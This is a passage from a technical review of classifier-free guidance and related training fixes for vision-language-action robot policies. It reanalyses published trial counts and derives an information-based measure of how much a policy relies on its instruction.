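| | cup in the basket | 10 → 9 | 2 → 6 |
| Pick up the cup | Rubik's Cube | 6 → 9 | 5 → 8 |
| | basketball | 7 → 8 | 6 → 7 |
| All twelve, out of 120 | | 81 → 96 | 46 → 73 |

The scene with three identical cups was the hardest. When told "left", the robot reached for the left cup in 2 of 10 trials without guidance and 3 of 10 with it. Across both new instructions in that scene, it reached for the middle cup in 15 of 20 trials without guidance and 12 of 20 with it. In the scene with the mustard and the Pringles, guidance completely stopped the robot from choosing the wrong object.

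Ten trials of one instruction give only a rough estimate of a policy's success rate. If the policy succeeds twice, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 3% to 56%. If the unguided policy succeeds in 2 of 10 trials, the guided policy would have to succeed in 8 of 10 for an exact test to find the difference significant at the 5% level, and no instruction in the table shows a change that large. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 20% from one of 30% takes about 290 trials with each policy.

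The twelve instructions together give much stronger evidence than any one alone. Completions rose for all twelve, which would happen by chance at most once in about 4,000 experiments. The pooled gain is 22.5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 35. The gain in choosing the named target is 12.5 points, a little over two standard errors. These uncertainty estimates treat the trials as independent and cover only the six scenes tested, so they are less informative about other scenes.

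Completions rose more than correct choices did, whereas in simulation correct choices rose more. A third of the extra completions came from one scene, where the robot usually chose the right destination for the cup even without guidance but rarely finished. π0.5 may also have learned enough from the single demonstration of each new task for guidance to help it finish, an advantage LIBERO-CF's policies lacked.

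The published averages are smaller, at 9.4 points for grounding and 17.2 for success, because they include the six habitual instructions. The robot completed 48 of 60 trials on those instructions without guidance and 52 with it, so guidance showed no sign of harming performance on the old tasks. Fang and colleagues report a grounding gain of 16.6 points for the two scenes that test spatial words, but the gain calculated from their trial counts is 5 points.

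Four further instructions involved several steps. When asked to pour Sprite or Fanta instead of Coke, the robot chose the right drink in 19 of 20 trials with guidance and 15 without, but poured successfully in only 8 either way. When asked to put only an apple on a tray, it stopped after the apple in 7 of 10 trials with guidance and 2 without. In most of the other trials, it went on to add the banana, as it had in training. When the instruction reversed the order of the fruit, successes fell from 5 without guidance to 4 with it. Fang and colleagues say that success improved in all these variants, but the counts show an improvement only in the apple-only task.

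Testing both policies on the same object positions makes a small number of trials more informative, because an awkward placement then affects both equally. *DeRail* did this in its real-robot test, with 20 trials per setting. Across four settings in which the instruction switched between a red and a blue block, π0 succeeded in 22 of 80 trials without steering toward the new instruction and in 52 of 80 with it.

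### Success without an instruction

*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (ACL 2026) measures robustness in a way that rewards the opposite of instruction following. Its method, Residual Semantic Steering, fine-tunes the policy on a language model's paraphrases of each instruction and applies classifier-free guidance with the images kept in both predictions.

The researchers damaged LIBERO's instructions by shuffling the words, masking 20 to 80% of them, replacing the sentence with "do something", or deleting it. They still scored the robot on the original task. Guidance alone, at w = 1.5, raised π0's success rate under blank instructions from 25.2% to 63.4%, and π0.5's from 50.1% to 70.5%.

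This rise must come from training rather than from guidance during generation. If the instruction is blank and the null instruction is also empty text, the two predictions are identical, so the difference that w multiplies is zero. The researchers report separate training-loss curves for the versions with guidance, which indicates that these were fine-tuned separately. Language dropout is the most likely cause of the improvement.

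A sweep over guidance scales supports this interpretation. The first row for each policy shows the ordinary version, and the other rows show the versions prepared for guidance. Figures are percent success rates on the original task, averaged over LIBERO's four suites.

| Policy | w | Original instruction | 40% of words masked | 80% masked | "Do something" | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | ordinary | 94.2 | 42.5 | 7.8 | 26.3 | 25.2 |
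| π0 | 1.25 | 92.5 | 61.0 | 24.2 | 63.4 | 63.3 |
| π0 | 1.5 | 90.7 | 55.1 | 18.0 | 62.5 | 63.4 |
| π0 | 2.0 | 89.5 | 45.5 | 9.0 | 62.1 | 66.2 |
| π0 | 3.0 | 82.0 | 25.8 | 1.9 | 58.8 | 64.0 |
| π0.5 | ordinary | 95.2 | 82.7 | 55.5 | 46.9 | 50.1 |
| π0.5 | 1.05 | 97.5 | 84.3 | 71.8 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| π0.5 | 1.5 | 96.7 | 86.7 | 71.1 | 69.1 | 70.5 |
| π0.5 | 3.0 | 96.5 | 87.6 | 55.7 | 68.6 | 68.8 |

Under blank instructions, the scores barely change with w. π0.5 already shows its full gain at w = 1.05, where guidance is almost off. The scale matters when the instruction contains words, and raising it mostly hurts π0. Between w = 1.25 and w = 3.0, π0's success falls from 92.5% to 82.0% under the original instructions and from 24.2% to 1.9% with 80% of the words masked. π0 has its best average at the smallest scale tested. There is no run of the retrained π0 at w = 1, so it is possible that training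 produced all of the improvement and guidance reduced it.

π0.5 tolerates strong guidance much better, and with 40% of the words masked it gains 3.3 points between w = 1.05 and w = 3.0. Enough words probably remain there to identify the task. With 80% masked, strong guidance amplifies the response to a sentence that is mostly masks, and success falls by about 16 points.

After retraining, π0's score under blank instructions rose from 41.2% to 95.4% on Object, from 29.8% to 77.4% on Spatial and from 25.2% to 74.0% on Long. On Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the task, it rose only from 4.6% to 6.8%. The retrained π0.5 scored 99.4%, 87.0%, 84.8% and 10.8% on the four suites, in the same order. These scores are close to those Lian and colleagues obtained from a policy trained on images alone. Retraining improved the policies' unconditional prediction, which is useful for guidance. It hardly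 made them more robust, because completing the habitual task when nobody has asked for it is not instruction following.

The blank and "do something" tests are two of the nine conditions in the headline average, but they account for about two thirds of π0's 12.1-point gain and more than half of π0.5's 8.5-point gain.

Guidance made the policies much more likely to carry out the scene's usual task when the instruction was only "do something". Success rose from 26.3% to 62.5% for π0 and from 46.9% to 69.1% for π0.5, and on the Object suite it reached 96.2% and 99.2%. The paper's stated limitations describe different behavior. They warn that a guided policy may hesitate or stay still when an instruction is this vague, because guidance suppresses actions that only the scene suggests, and they present this as a safeguard against running on autopilot. A vague instruction probably produces nearly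 the same prediction as an empty one, which leaves guidance with little to suppress.

The Goal suite offers better evidence. With 40% of the words masked, guidance and its associated training raised π0's score from 33.0% to 44.8% but lowered π0.5's from 67.6% to 64.6%. The researchers also rewrote Goal instructions in five ways, for example by describing a wine bottle as a sealed container for "grape-based drinks". On these rewrites, guidance and its training raised π0's average from 45.1% to 49.3%, a real but small gain, and π0.5's from 75.6% to 76.4%, which is within sampling error. Training π0 on paraphrases, without guidance, raised its average to 66.8%.

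The closest that work came to a counterfactual test was an experiment that withheld two Goal tasks from training, then briefly fine-tuned the policy on a few demonstrations of them. The objects were familiar, but their combination with the goal was new. Averaged over three lengths of fine-tuning, π0.5 had a success rate of 49.7%, and the version with guidance had 48.0%. After ten steps, when the policy had trained least on the new tasks, the guided version succeeded in 17% of trials and the ordinary one in 27%.

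## Failures that guidance does not correct, and training that addresses them

Guidance strengthens the effect that an instruction already has. When a robot fails to do as instructed, the instruction may have no effect, it may trigger a memorized movement that no longer suits the scene, or it may bring the hand to the right object when the policy lacks the skill to finish the task. The table shows the predicted effect of guidance on each fault and where researchers have tested the prediction.

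| Fault | What the robot does | What guidance should do | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | makes the same movement whatever the instruction | almost nothing | OpenVLA-OFT |
| Memorized movement | goes where the named object stood in training | strengthen the wrong movement too | π0.5 |
| Missing skill | reaches the named object, then fails | improve the choice of object, not the handling | π0.5, in small trials |

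Training-free guidance provides the clearest test of the first prediction, because its language gap is zero if the network ignores the instruction. On the CF-Object suite of LIBERO-CF, Fang and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT touched the named object in 2.0% of trials without guidance and 1.6% with it, even at w = 3. With guidance, it still completed the scene's usual task in 94.4% of trials, compared with 97.6% without it.

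### Reaching for where the object used to be

A memorized movement is easy to mistake for a vision shortcut because either can send the gripper to the wrong object. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* distinguishes the two with two tests on five LIBERO-Object tasks, recording where the gripper first closes.

In one test, the named object was swapped with another while the instruction stayed the same. Five of the six VLAs tested closed the gripper at the object's old position in 796 of 800 trials. π0.5 did so in 121 of 200 trials and closed on the moved object in 42. The test doesn't show what caused this, because a policy could reach for the old position by relying on either the familiar scene or the familiar instruction.

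In the other test, the scene stayed the same but the instruction named a different object, which had been in another place in its own training task. A policy that follows the scene should go to the location used in the scene's usual task. One that has memorized a movement for each instruction should go to where the named object was in training, and one that locates the object in the image should go to the object itself. The table counts where the gripper first closes. SmolVLA and TurboVLA are two other VLAs, and π0-FAST is a version of π0 that generates discrete action tokens.

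| Policy | Trials | Place of the scene's usual task | Named object's training place | Named object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

The three π policies respond to language, since a new instruction usually sends the hand somewhere new, but the hand doesn't go to the named object. Memorization may also account for part of the 28% success that Xie and Alanwar measured when they swapped π0.5's instructions on the Object suite, because the memorized movement is correct whenever the named object is in the same place as in training.

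### What guidance does to a memorized movement

In π0.5, the instruction can affect the action network by two routes, because the network attends both to the words directly and to image features that already carry information from the words. The researchers moved the object named in the instruction, then blocked each route in turn. They counted a reach when the gripper closed on the object, except in tasks where the object's new position was one the policy might have learned from another task. Ordinary π0.5 had 29 reaches in 200 trials. The number fell to 0 when the route through the image features was blocked and rose to 64 when the direct route was blocked.

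The same instruction therefore steers the hand toward the object by one route and toward the object's old position by the other. In the original scenes the object is still in that position, so the conflict is hidden. In those scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked.

Ordinary guidance removes the whole instruction from the reference prediction, so the language gap includes both the effect through the image and the direct effect. Suppose the hand would go to 0 cm without an instruction, the route through the image moves it 2 cm toward the object, and the direct route moves it 6 cm away. If the effects add, the policy aims at −4 cm, and guidance at w = 1.5 moves the aim to −6 cm, further from the object. If the two strengths were swapped, the same guidance would move the aim from +4 to +6 cm. Guidance should therefore improve the aim for some objects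 and worsen it for others.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* tested this with training-free CAG on π0.5 at w = 1.5. Guidance improved reaching for the orange juice, but for the alphabet soup it cut reaches from 21 to 5 in 50 trials. Most of the gripper's first closes were on the butter, which now stood where the soup had been. So guidance strengthened the memorized movement for at least one object.

The researchers' own method, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), treats the two routes separately. At each sampling step it computes the ordinary velocity v and two more, each with one connection blocked. Let v_image be the change in v that comes from letting the main camera's image features read the object names, and v_direct the change from letting the action network read the instruction. The sampler then uses

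v_PSG = v + 5 · v_image − v_direct

Each cell below gives the percentage of trials with a reach, then the percentage with task success. For original LIBERO, the table gives only the task success percentage.

| Test | π0.5 | π0.5 with CAG | π0.5 with PSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved objects, Object suite | 22.0 / 16.6 | 26.6 / 16.4 | 52.6 / 40.8 |
| Moved objects, Goal suite | 75.8 / 33.2 | 66.8 / 26.6 | 87.0 / 40.8 |
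| Moved objects, Spatial suite | 90.0 / 45.2 | 90.0 / 45.8 | 90.0 / 52.4 |
| New instruction, same scene | 44.6 / 29.6 | 47.7 / 32.1 | 50.4 / 34.3 |
| LIBERO-CF, three suites | 17.7 / 12.3 | 24.7 / 17.9 | 30.9 / 18.2 |
| Original LIBERO | 96.7 | 87.7 | 95.2 |

CAG helps when the instruction is new, but has no effect or does harm when the objects have moved. Its drop on the Goal suite is about three standard errors. The nine-point drop on the original tasks is also far too large to be chance, and it contradicts the impression from Fang and colleagues' robot trials that guidance does not hurt performance on the usual tasks.

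PSG takes about 0.25 seconds per chunk, compared with 0.24 for CAG and roughly 0.16 without guidance. The researchers chose its weights on tasks that overlap with the evaluation, but success still rose from 13.9% to 28.2% on Object trials that shared neither a task nor a starting state with that selection. The gain depends on the policy being able to find the object. PSG gained nothing for the barbecue sauce, whose name drew no particular attention to the bottle. On π0, whose attention doesn't follow moved objects, PSG produced 6 reaches and no successes in 500 trials.

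Residual Semantic Steering, a guided policy that also involves fine-tuning, did much better on moved objects. It reached 78.8% of them on the Object suite and succeeded in 54.8% of trials. The fine-tuning is more likely than the guidance to be the cause, since CAG achieved little there without fine-tuning, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

### Swapping the task state inside the policy

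In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) reached a similar diagnosis by watching failing robots. They changed instructions or layouts in 381 trials of π0.5 and labeled each trial by hand. The robot performed the scene's original task in 52% of trials, another task from training in 15%, and the changed request, at least approximately, in 27%. It moved without any recognizable plan in only 4%.

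The robot still used vision to guide these movements. In nine trials, the experimenters put a different object in the target's usual place and shifted it by 10 cm. The robot adjusted to the shift every time and picked up the wrong object.

To test whether an internal task state selects the movement, one experiment replaced the features that π0.5's action network reads. At every call, the network received features computed from another task's first image and instruction. The hand ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, and in none of the 200 control trials. Completion of the original task fell from 200 trials to zero. The same swap in Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7 redirected the hand in 121 of 200 trials. Neither policy ever completed the other task, perhaps because the swap also deprived it of current images.

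The swap changed images and words together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction. Chen and colleagues isolated that effect by keeping π0.5's images fixed for a single call and swapping in only the features from a different instruction. The resulting change in the action had an average cosine similarity of 0.44 with the demonstrated movement for that instruction, compared with 0.18 for other tasks.

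These experiments didn't include guidance, so its effect here is an inference. If the instruction moves GR00T-N1.7 toward a demonstrated trajectory, guidance should push it further along that trajectory. This effect may also help explain why guidance on LIBERO-CF produced so many trials in which π0.5 completed neither the named task nor the usual one. In some of those trials, the robot may have been attempting a third task whose instruction resembled the new wording.

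Chen and colleagues also found an error in LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark that supplies many of these tests. When the task changes, its released evaluation code gives the policy the old instruction but scores it on the new task, so scores for changed tasks from uncorrected code are not evidence about instruction following. The maintainers have acknowledged the error.

### Instructions about how to do a task

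A policy can respond to the name of a task without using further detail in the instruction. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the developers of ACG) distinguishes instructions about what to do ("put the carrot on the plate") from instructions about how to do it ("grasp the carrot by its green end").

One study collected 684 failed trials from five VLAs in SimplerEnv and showed a video of each to a vision-language model, which wrote a correction of one or two sentences. The robot then tried again from the same starting state. It succeeded in 70 trials with the correction and in 56 with a reversed correction (for example, "left" instead of "right"). The difference was not significant for any of the five policies. A manual check of 50 corrections found that 44 matched the failure, so inaccurate corrections can't explain most of the repeated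 failures.

Retrying with new random noise succeeded in 143 trials. That comparison puts the corrections at a disadvantage, because they reused the noise that had just led to a failure. But advice didn't help in ordinary operation either, where success fell by 11.8 to 17.4 points when a second model watched the robot and added guidance at every check. The words evidently affected the policies, but not in line with their meaning.

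Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was the training data, which pairs a single sentence with a whole demonstration, even though the robot approaches, grasps and carries in the course of it. They retrained the five policies with an extra sentence describing the movement in each segment, then compared the paths the policies took under a correction and under its reverse. The retrained policies moved further in the correction's direction under the correction than under its reverse in about 84% of trials, compared with about 53% for controls and 50% expected by chance.

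Task success didn't improve consistently. The new skill was also narrow. In a test with a transparent barrier, the instruction named the open side, but the robot went over the barrier in every successful trial. When the instruction named the part of the carrot to grasp or the half of a towel to place a spoon on, the retrained policies complied in 35% and 44% of their successful trials, respectively, where chance is again 50%. Few training sentences mentioned such details, and most described directions.

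The main experiments include no guidance. Guidance would probably do little for the original policies, because their response to added detail has no reliable direction. The retrained policies do respond to "left" and "up", so guidance could amplify that response. The reference prediction should keep the task sentence and omit only the detail, because otherwise guidance would also amplify the effect of the task sentence. Neither of these expectations about guidance has been tested.

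### LangForce and the log-likelihood ratio

If a policy ignores its instruction, training has to give it a reason to use the words. LangForce, by Lian and colleagues, does this by rewarding actions that are more probable with the instruction than without it:

log π(a | o, ℓ) − log p(a | o) = log p(ℓ | a, o) − log p(ℓ | o)

The gradient of this ratio with respect to the action is the score difference that guidance multiplies. Guidance enlarges this difference while the robot is running, whereas LangForce aims to train the policy to produce a larger difference without guidance.

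To obtain both predictions from one model, LangForce adds 64 learned tokens, called action queries, and passes only their features to the action network. The vision-language model reads its input from left to right. Queries placed after the instruction can use the images and the words, while queries placed before it can use only the images. The loss is

L = 0.7 · L_both + 0.3 · L_images − 0.1 · L_ratio

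where L_both and L_images are flow-matching losses for the two placements. L_ratio measures how much better the model predicts the instruction from the images and the image-only queries than from the images alone.

This last term is a questionable substitute for the ratio. The image-only queries can't contain any information about the instruction beyond what is in the images, and the subtracted part doesn't affect training because Lian and colleagues block its gradient. The term therefore comes close to training the model to predict the instruction from the scene. This may still help by preserving the model's language ability. After training, LangForce could still solve a written mathematics problem, while the ordinary version produced gibberish.

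LangForce raised average success on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 57.5% with the queries alone and to 66.5% with the full objective. On RoboCasa, it raised success from 47.8% to 52.6%. In a real-robot test with four vegetables and 100 demonstrations of each in the same scene, LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the ordinary policy in 71. However, the vegetable data contain several tasks per scene, so this test doesn't cover the problem LangForce was designed to fix. Like the other policies in the study of corrections, LangForce rarely recovered from failures, doing so in 5 of 84 cases with accurate advice and 1 with reversed advice. It needs only one prediction at run time, so it takes less computation than guidance.

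### Changing the data

A more direct remedy is to change the training data so that the scene alone does not reveal the task. Chen and colleagues describe CAST, a relabeling method by Glossop and colleagues (2025), as keeping the observation fixed while changing both the instruction and the action. Glossop and colleagues found that these counterfactual labels improve instruction following.

The earlier bowl example shows why this should work. If 10% of the training examples have "left" in the instruction and move the bowl left, the average action becomes 0.8, and ignoring the instruction, which previously added nothing to the squared error, now adds 0.36.

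That wouldn't necessarily stop a policy from memorizing movements, because it could still learn one fixed path per instruction. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the instruction and change the scene, so that the same words require different actions. Their method, Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT), mirrors or shifts the layout of a simulated scene, transforms the demonstrated path to match, replays it, and keeps the replays that succeed. It then trains the policy on each demonstration together with its counterpart.

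With the same number of training steps and batch size, ECT raised π0.5's average success from 36% to 59% with swapped objects and from 21% to 28% with changed tasks. By contrast, using all of the original demonstrations instead of a quarter of them left success with swapped objects nearly unchanged on three suites and lowered it on the fourth.

A real robot arm trained on 400 demonstrations in one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials at new positions. With the same number of demonstrations spread over four layouts, it succeeded in 30, and training on them in pairs raised that to 35. The new scene has to look different, though. When Chen and colleagues first mirrored the Object scenes from front to back, the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

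### Putting the instruction into the noise

Cocos, by Dong and colleagues, is meant to prevent loss collapse, or averaging over instructions. Ordinary flow matching draws its starting noise from the same distribution for every instruction. Cocos draws it from a distribution whose center depends on the images and the instruction:

ε ~ N(α · F(o, ℓ), β²)

Here F is a small encoder that compresses the conditions to the size of an action chunk, α sets how far they shift the center of the noise, and β is the spread of the noise, 0.2 by default. If "right" centered the noise at +0.5 and "left" at −0.5, the two distributions would hardly overlap, so even a network that did not use the words would start from different inputs for each instruction.

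For a small policy of about 40 million parameters, Cocos raised average success on LIBERO from 86.5% to 94.8%, and on its Goal suite from 82.9% to 93.8%. Over 30 tasks in MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, average success rose from 59.5% to 74.8%. The spread β must be chosen carefully, since β = 0.1 gave only 77.5% on LIBERO, worse than ordinary noise. These results all come from trained tasks with their usual instructions, so they don't show whether Cocos helps with counterfactual instructions.

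Cocos may also be awkward to combine with guidance. It puts information about the instruction into the noisy action, and that information remains when the words are removed from the second prediction. The language gap would then understate what the instruction contributes. Dong and colleagues report no results for this combination.

### Adding demonstrations to guidance

A policy can benefit from both guidance and extra data. Fang and colleagues repeated four of their real-robot tests with policies fine-tuned on zero or two demonstrations of each new task instead of one. The table shows the number of successes in ten trials, first without guidance and then with it.

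| Demonstrations per new task | Left cup | Right cup | Cup on the plate | Cup in the basket | Total out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 3 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 3 → 8 |
| 1 | 1 → 3 | 3 → 4 | 2 → 7 | 2 → 6 | 8 → 20 |
| 2 | 4 → 8 | 2 → 5 | 8 → 9 | 8 → 8 | 22 → 30 |

One demonstration with guidance did about as well as two without it. The gain from guidance was about three standard errors with one demonstration and just under two standard errors with two demonstrations, so the totals are more reliable than any single cell.

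With no demonstrations, guidance helped only on the plate task, which the policy could already do sometimes. Fang and colleagues conclude that guidance can't create a skill that is entirely absent. That plausibly explains the basket result. But the left and right cups are identical to the middle one, which π0.5 had 20 demonstrations of grasping. For those cups, the policy may have lacked the connection between the word "left" and a place on the table, which is closer to an instruction without effect than to a missing skill.

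### Choosing between guidance and retraining

Two quick tests with guidance turned off indicate which remedy to try. In the first, the developer gives a new instruction in a familiar scene. In the second, the developer moves the named object and repeats its usual instruction. In both tests, the developer notes where the gripper first closes.

Guidance is worth trying first if the robot sometimes goes to the named object and otherwise does its usual task. A policy that makes the same movement under every instruction needs retraining, preferably on scenes where different instructions require different actions. LangForce is an option if collecting such data is too expensive.

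If the robot reaches for the object's old location, ordinary guidance may work for the orange juice and fail for the soup. PSG is a better choice if the policy can locate the moved object, but it requires access to the network's attention. For other policies, the most promising fix is demonstrating the same instruction in several visibly different layouts, as ECT does. If the robot reaches the right object but then fumbles, adding demonstrations of the task is a better first step than raising the guidance scale, since a larger scale can make the grasp less accurate.

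## Turning the language gap into a measure

A developer can compute the language gap, the difference that guidance amplifies, from recorded images before running any robot trials. Turning the gap into a measure of how much the policy relies on language takes more care, because different ways of summarizing it can give conflicting results.

### Four candidate measures

The simplest candidate is the mean squared velocity gap at one noise level:

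G(τ) = E ‖v_cond − v_uncond‖²

Both predictions start from the same noisy action, and the average runs over many such actions. The gap is in squared action units, so its value depends on how the developer scales the actions. It also depends on τ, and measuring it at only one noise level can miss an effect entirely. Suppose a policy takes the middle of three cups without an instruction, and takes the left or right cup equally often when told to pick an outer one. The average action is the same in both cases, so the gap at pure noise is zero.

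Another option is to add up the gap over all noise levels, with more weight on the low ones:

D = ∫₀¹ (1 − τ)/τ · G(τ) dτ

For exact predictions, D measures information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and does not depend on the scale of the actions. But it has no upper limit, and it counts every detectable change in the action, including unimportant ones.

A developer can also generate two finished chunks from the same starting noise, one with the instruction and one without, and measure the distance between them. This distance is in centimeters, which are easy to interpret, and it reflects the whole sampling process. However, a short delay in the movement can produce a large distance even when the hand ends at the same cup.

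The change in how often the policy chooses each target, in percentage points, is the measure closest to what a user cares about. *Reasoning as a Distribution* measured it in robot trials. The developer has to list the possible targets and decide which one each action chunk is heading for, which may be unclear when the chunk is short. The measure also misses any change in the actions that leaves the target the same.

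The table applies all four to the two-cup policy. The cups are 10 cm to either side of the hand, and one action unit equals 10 cm. The instruction "Pick up the right cup" raises the probability of the right cup from 0.1 to 0.3, while full obedience would raise it to 1.

| Measure | Unit | From 0.1 to 0.3 | From 0.1 to 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared velocity gap at pure noise | squared action units | 0.16 | 3.24 | 5% |
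| Weighted integral | nats | 0.154 | 2.303 | 7% |
| Average distance between chunks | cm | 4 | 18 | 22% |
| Change in target choice | percentage points | 20 | 90 | 22% |

The same policy is 5%, 7% or 22% of the way to fully following instructions, depending on the measure. The average distance is 4 cm, but no pair of chunks is 4 cm apart, since 80% of pairs end at the same cup and the other 20% end 20 cm apart.

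### From squared error to information

The weight (1 − τ)/τ comes from the I-MMSE theorem, which Guo, Shamai and Verdú proved in 2005. The theorem relates the information that survives in a noisy signal to the error of the best possible estimate of the original. *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied it to conditional diffusion models, and *MMG* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used it to build an estimator of mutual information.

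Fix the images o. Dividing the noisy action by τ gives x_τ/τ = ((1 − τ)/τ) · A + ε, which is the action plus noise of unit variance. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore γ = ((1 − τ)/τ)². The derivation has five steps:

1. The instruction affects x_τ only through the action A. The information that x_τ carries about the instruction is therefore I(A; x_τ | o) − I(A; x_τ | o, ℓ).
2. By the theorem, each of these two terms grows with γ at half the squared error of the best estimate of A. The information about the instruction thus grows at the rate ½ · (E‖A − Â_uncond‖² − E‖A − Â_cond‖²).
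3. The error of the best conditional estimate is uncorrelated with anything computed from the same inputs, since otherwise a better estimate would exist. The difference in step 2 therefore equals E‖Â_cond − Â_uncond‖².
4. Since Â = x − τ·v, that quantity is τ² · G(τ). Differentiating γ gives dγ = −2(1 − τ)/τ³ dτ.
5. At τ = 1 the noisy action carries no information, and at τ = 0 it is the action itself. Integrating between the two gives the total.

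I(A; ℓ | o) = ½ ∫₀¹ τ² G(τ) · 2(1 − τ)/τ³ dτ = ∫₀¹ (1 − τ)/τ · G(τ) dτ

*ALICE* (Franzese, Rossi and Michiardi, 2026) proves the same identity for this path using a different argument. It also shows that, for a single instruction, the integral equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action distributions with and without that instruction, provided the noisy actions come from the policy's behavior under it. This divergence is the average of log(p_cond/p_uncond) over actions taken with the instruction. Averaging it over all instructions gives the mutual information.

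A Gaussian case confirms the formula. Suppose each instruction names a position on a line. The positions vary with variance 3, and people reach the named one with an error of variance 1, so without the instruction the action has variance 4. The information is known to be ½ · ln(4/1) = 0.693 nats, or exactly one bit. The squared gap is

G(τ) = 4/(4(1 − τ)² + τ²) − 1/((1 − τ)² + τ²)

In terms of γ, the integral becomes ½ ∫₀^∞ [4/(1 + 4γ) − 1/(1 + γ)] dγ, which equals ½ ln 4 ≈ 0.693, as expected. Evaluating the original integral at only ten flow times (0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95) gives 0.695, so a coarse grid is enough when the effects are this broad.

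### The two cups in nats

For the two cups, the divergence follows directly from the probabilities:

D = 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.9) = 0.330 − 0.176 = 0.154

The maximum divergence depends on how unusual the request is. A policy that always obeys "pick up the right cup" would score ln(1/0.1) = 2.303 nats, but always obeying "pick up the left cup" would score only ln(1/0.9) = 0.105, because the policy would take the left cup nine times out of ten without the instruction. If 10% of the instructions in the data name the right cup, a perfectly obedient policy averages only 0.325 nats, the entropy of the instruction given the scene. A developer should therefore measure the divergence on counterfactual instructions, rather than average it over the instructions in the data, and report it next to its maximum.

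The measure also has no sign. A policy that never takes the right cup when told to also scores 0.105 nats, even though the instruction made it less likely to take that cup.

Small adjustments are a bigger problem. Suppose grasps of a cup scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, and an instruction moves the average grasp by 1 cm on the same cup. The divergence between two Gaussians of equal spread is the squared shift divided by twice the variance, here 1/(2 · 0.25) = 2 nats. This trivial shift scores almost as high as always choosing the cup the instruction names.

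Starting the integral at some τ_min above zero largely solves this. The integral still gives an exact divergence, now between actions blurred by noise with a standard deviation of τ_min/(1 − τ_min). At τ_min = 0.2, that is 0.25 action units, or 2.5 cm. The 1 cm shift then scores 0.08 nats instead of 2, while the choice between cups keeps more than 99% of its original 0.154 nats. D therefore mostly measures target choice when τ_min is somewhat below the distance between targets.

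### What a trained network changes

The identity holds only when both predictions are exact. In a trained network, the gap also includes the difference between the two predictions' errors, so any error they share cancels. *MINDE* (Franzese, Bounoua and Michiardi, 2023) derives the effect for an estimator that uses one network with a null condition, as a policy trained with language dropout does. The error in the estimate is the squared difference between the two prediction errors plus a term that can have either sign, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

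Prediction errors distort the measure most near τ = 0. At τ = 0, exact predictions with and without the instruction are equal, because the noisy action already is the clean action. A trained network may still leave a small gap between them, and the weight on that gap grows without limit as τ approaches 0. A constant leftover squared gap of 0.02 adds 0.07 nats if the integral starts at τ = 0.01 and 0.12 nats if it starts at 0.001, but less than 0.02 nats if it starts at 0.2.

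For D to be a mutual information, the unconditional prediction must also be the average over all the instructions that occur in the scene. An empty instruction does not provide this average if the network never trained on one. Finally, the divergence must be finite. If the policy never takes the right cup without an instruction, a single trial in which it takes that cup when instructed makes the divergence infinite.

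Tests on synthetic data, where the true information is known, suggest how accurate the estimate might be. On a benchmark of 40 distributions, the best version of MINDE came within about 0.1 nats on 35, after training on 100,000 samples of each. ALICE, a network that estimates information from samples of distributions it has not trained on, had an average error of 0.09 nats with 1,000 samples and 0.06 with 10,000. These errors are not much smaller than the two-cup policy's 0.154 nats. The benchmark also has at most 100 dimensions, while a chunk of 50 actions with seven numbers each has 350 dimensions. The integral can probably separate a policy that nearly ignores its instruction from one that obeys it, but not two policies that differ by 0.1 nats.

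### An estimation procedure

The following procedure estimates D for a flow-matching policy. The numbers are reasonable starting values, not tested optima.

1. Record about 50 states (images and joint positions) in familiar scenes, mostly from before the hand has approached any object. Use the same states for every policy in the comparison.
2. For each state, choose a feasible counterfactual instruction and let the policy generate 20 chunks with it at w = 1.
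3. Mix each chunk with fresh noise at the flow times 0.25, 0.35 and so on up to 0.95.
4. From each noisy action, predict the velocity once with the instruction and once with the null instruction.
5. Square the difference, sum it over the numbers in the chunk and multiply by (1 − τ)/τ. Average over chunks at each flow time, then add up the eight averages and multiply by the spacing, 0.1.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with a paraphrase of the instruction in place of the null instruction.

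Step 2 uses chunks from the policy because the divergence averages over what the policy does with the instruction. Demonstrated actions would instead test how the two predictions differ around human behavior, and most counterfactual instructions have no demonstrations. Most of the states come from before the hand approaches an object because, as *DeRail* showed, a nearby object can override the instruction.

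The two predictions in step 4 must start from the same noisy action, as in guidance, and both must be unguided. A guided velocity differs from the unconditional one by w times the gap, so using one would multiply D by w².

The two-cup example gives a rough idea of how many draws are needed. Its log(p_cond/p_uncond) has a standard deviation of about 0.6 nats, so averaging over 1,000 chunks would reduce the standard error to 0.02. The 16,000 velocity predictions take about as much compute as generating 1,600 chunks in ten steps each. At the 80 milliseconds per chunk that Fang and colleagues measured for π0.5, the whole procedure takes less than five minutes. Chunks from the same scene are not independent, so confidence intervals should come from resampling scenes.

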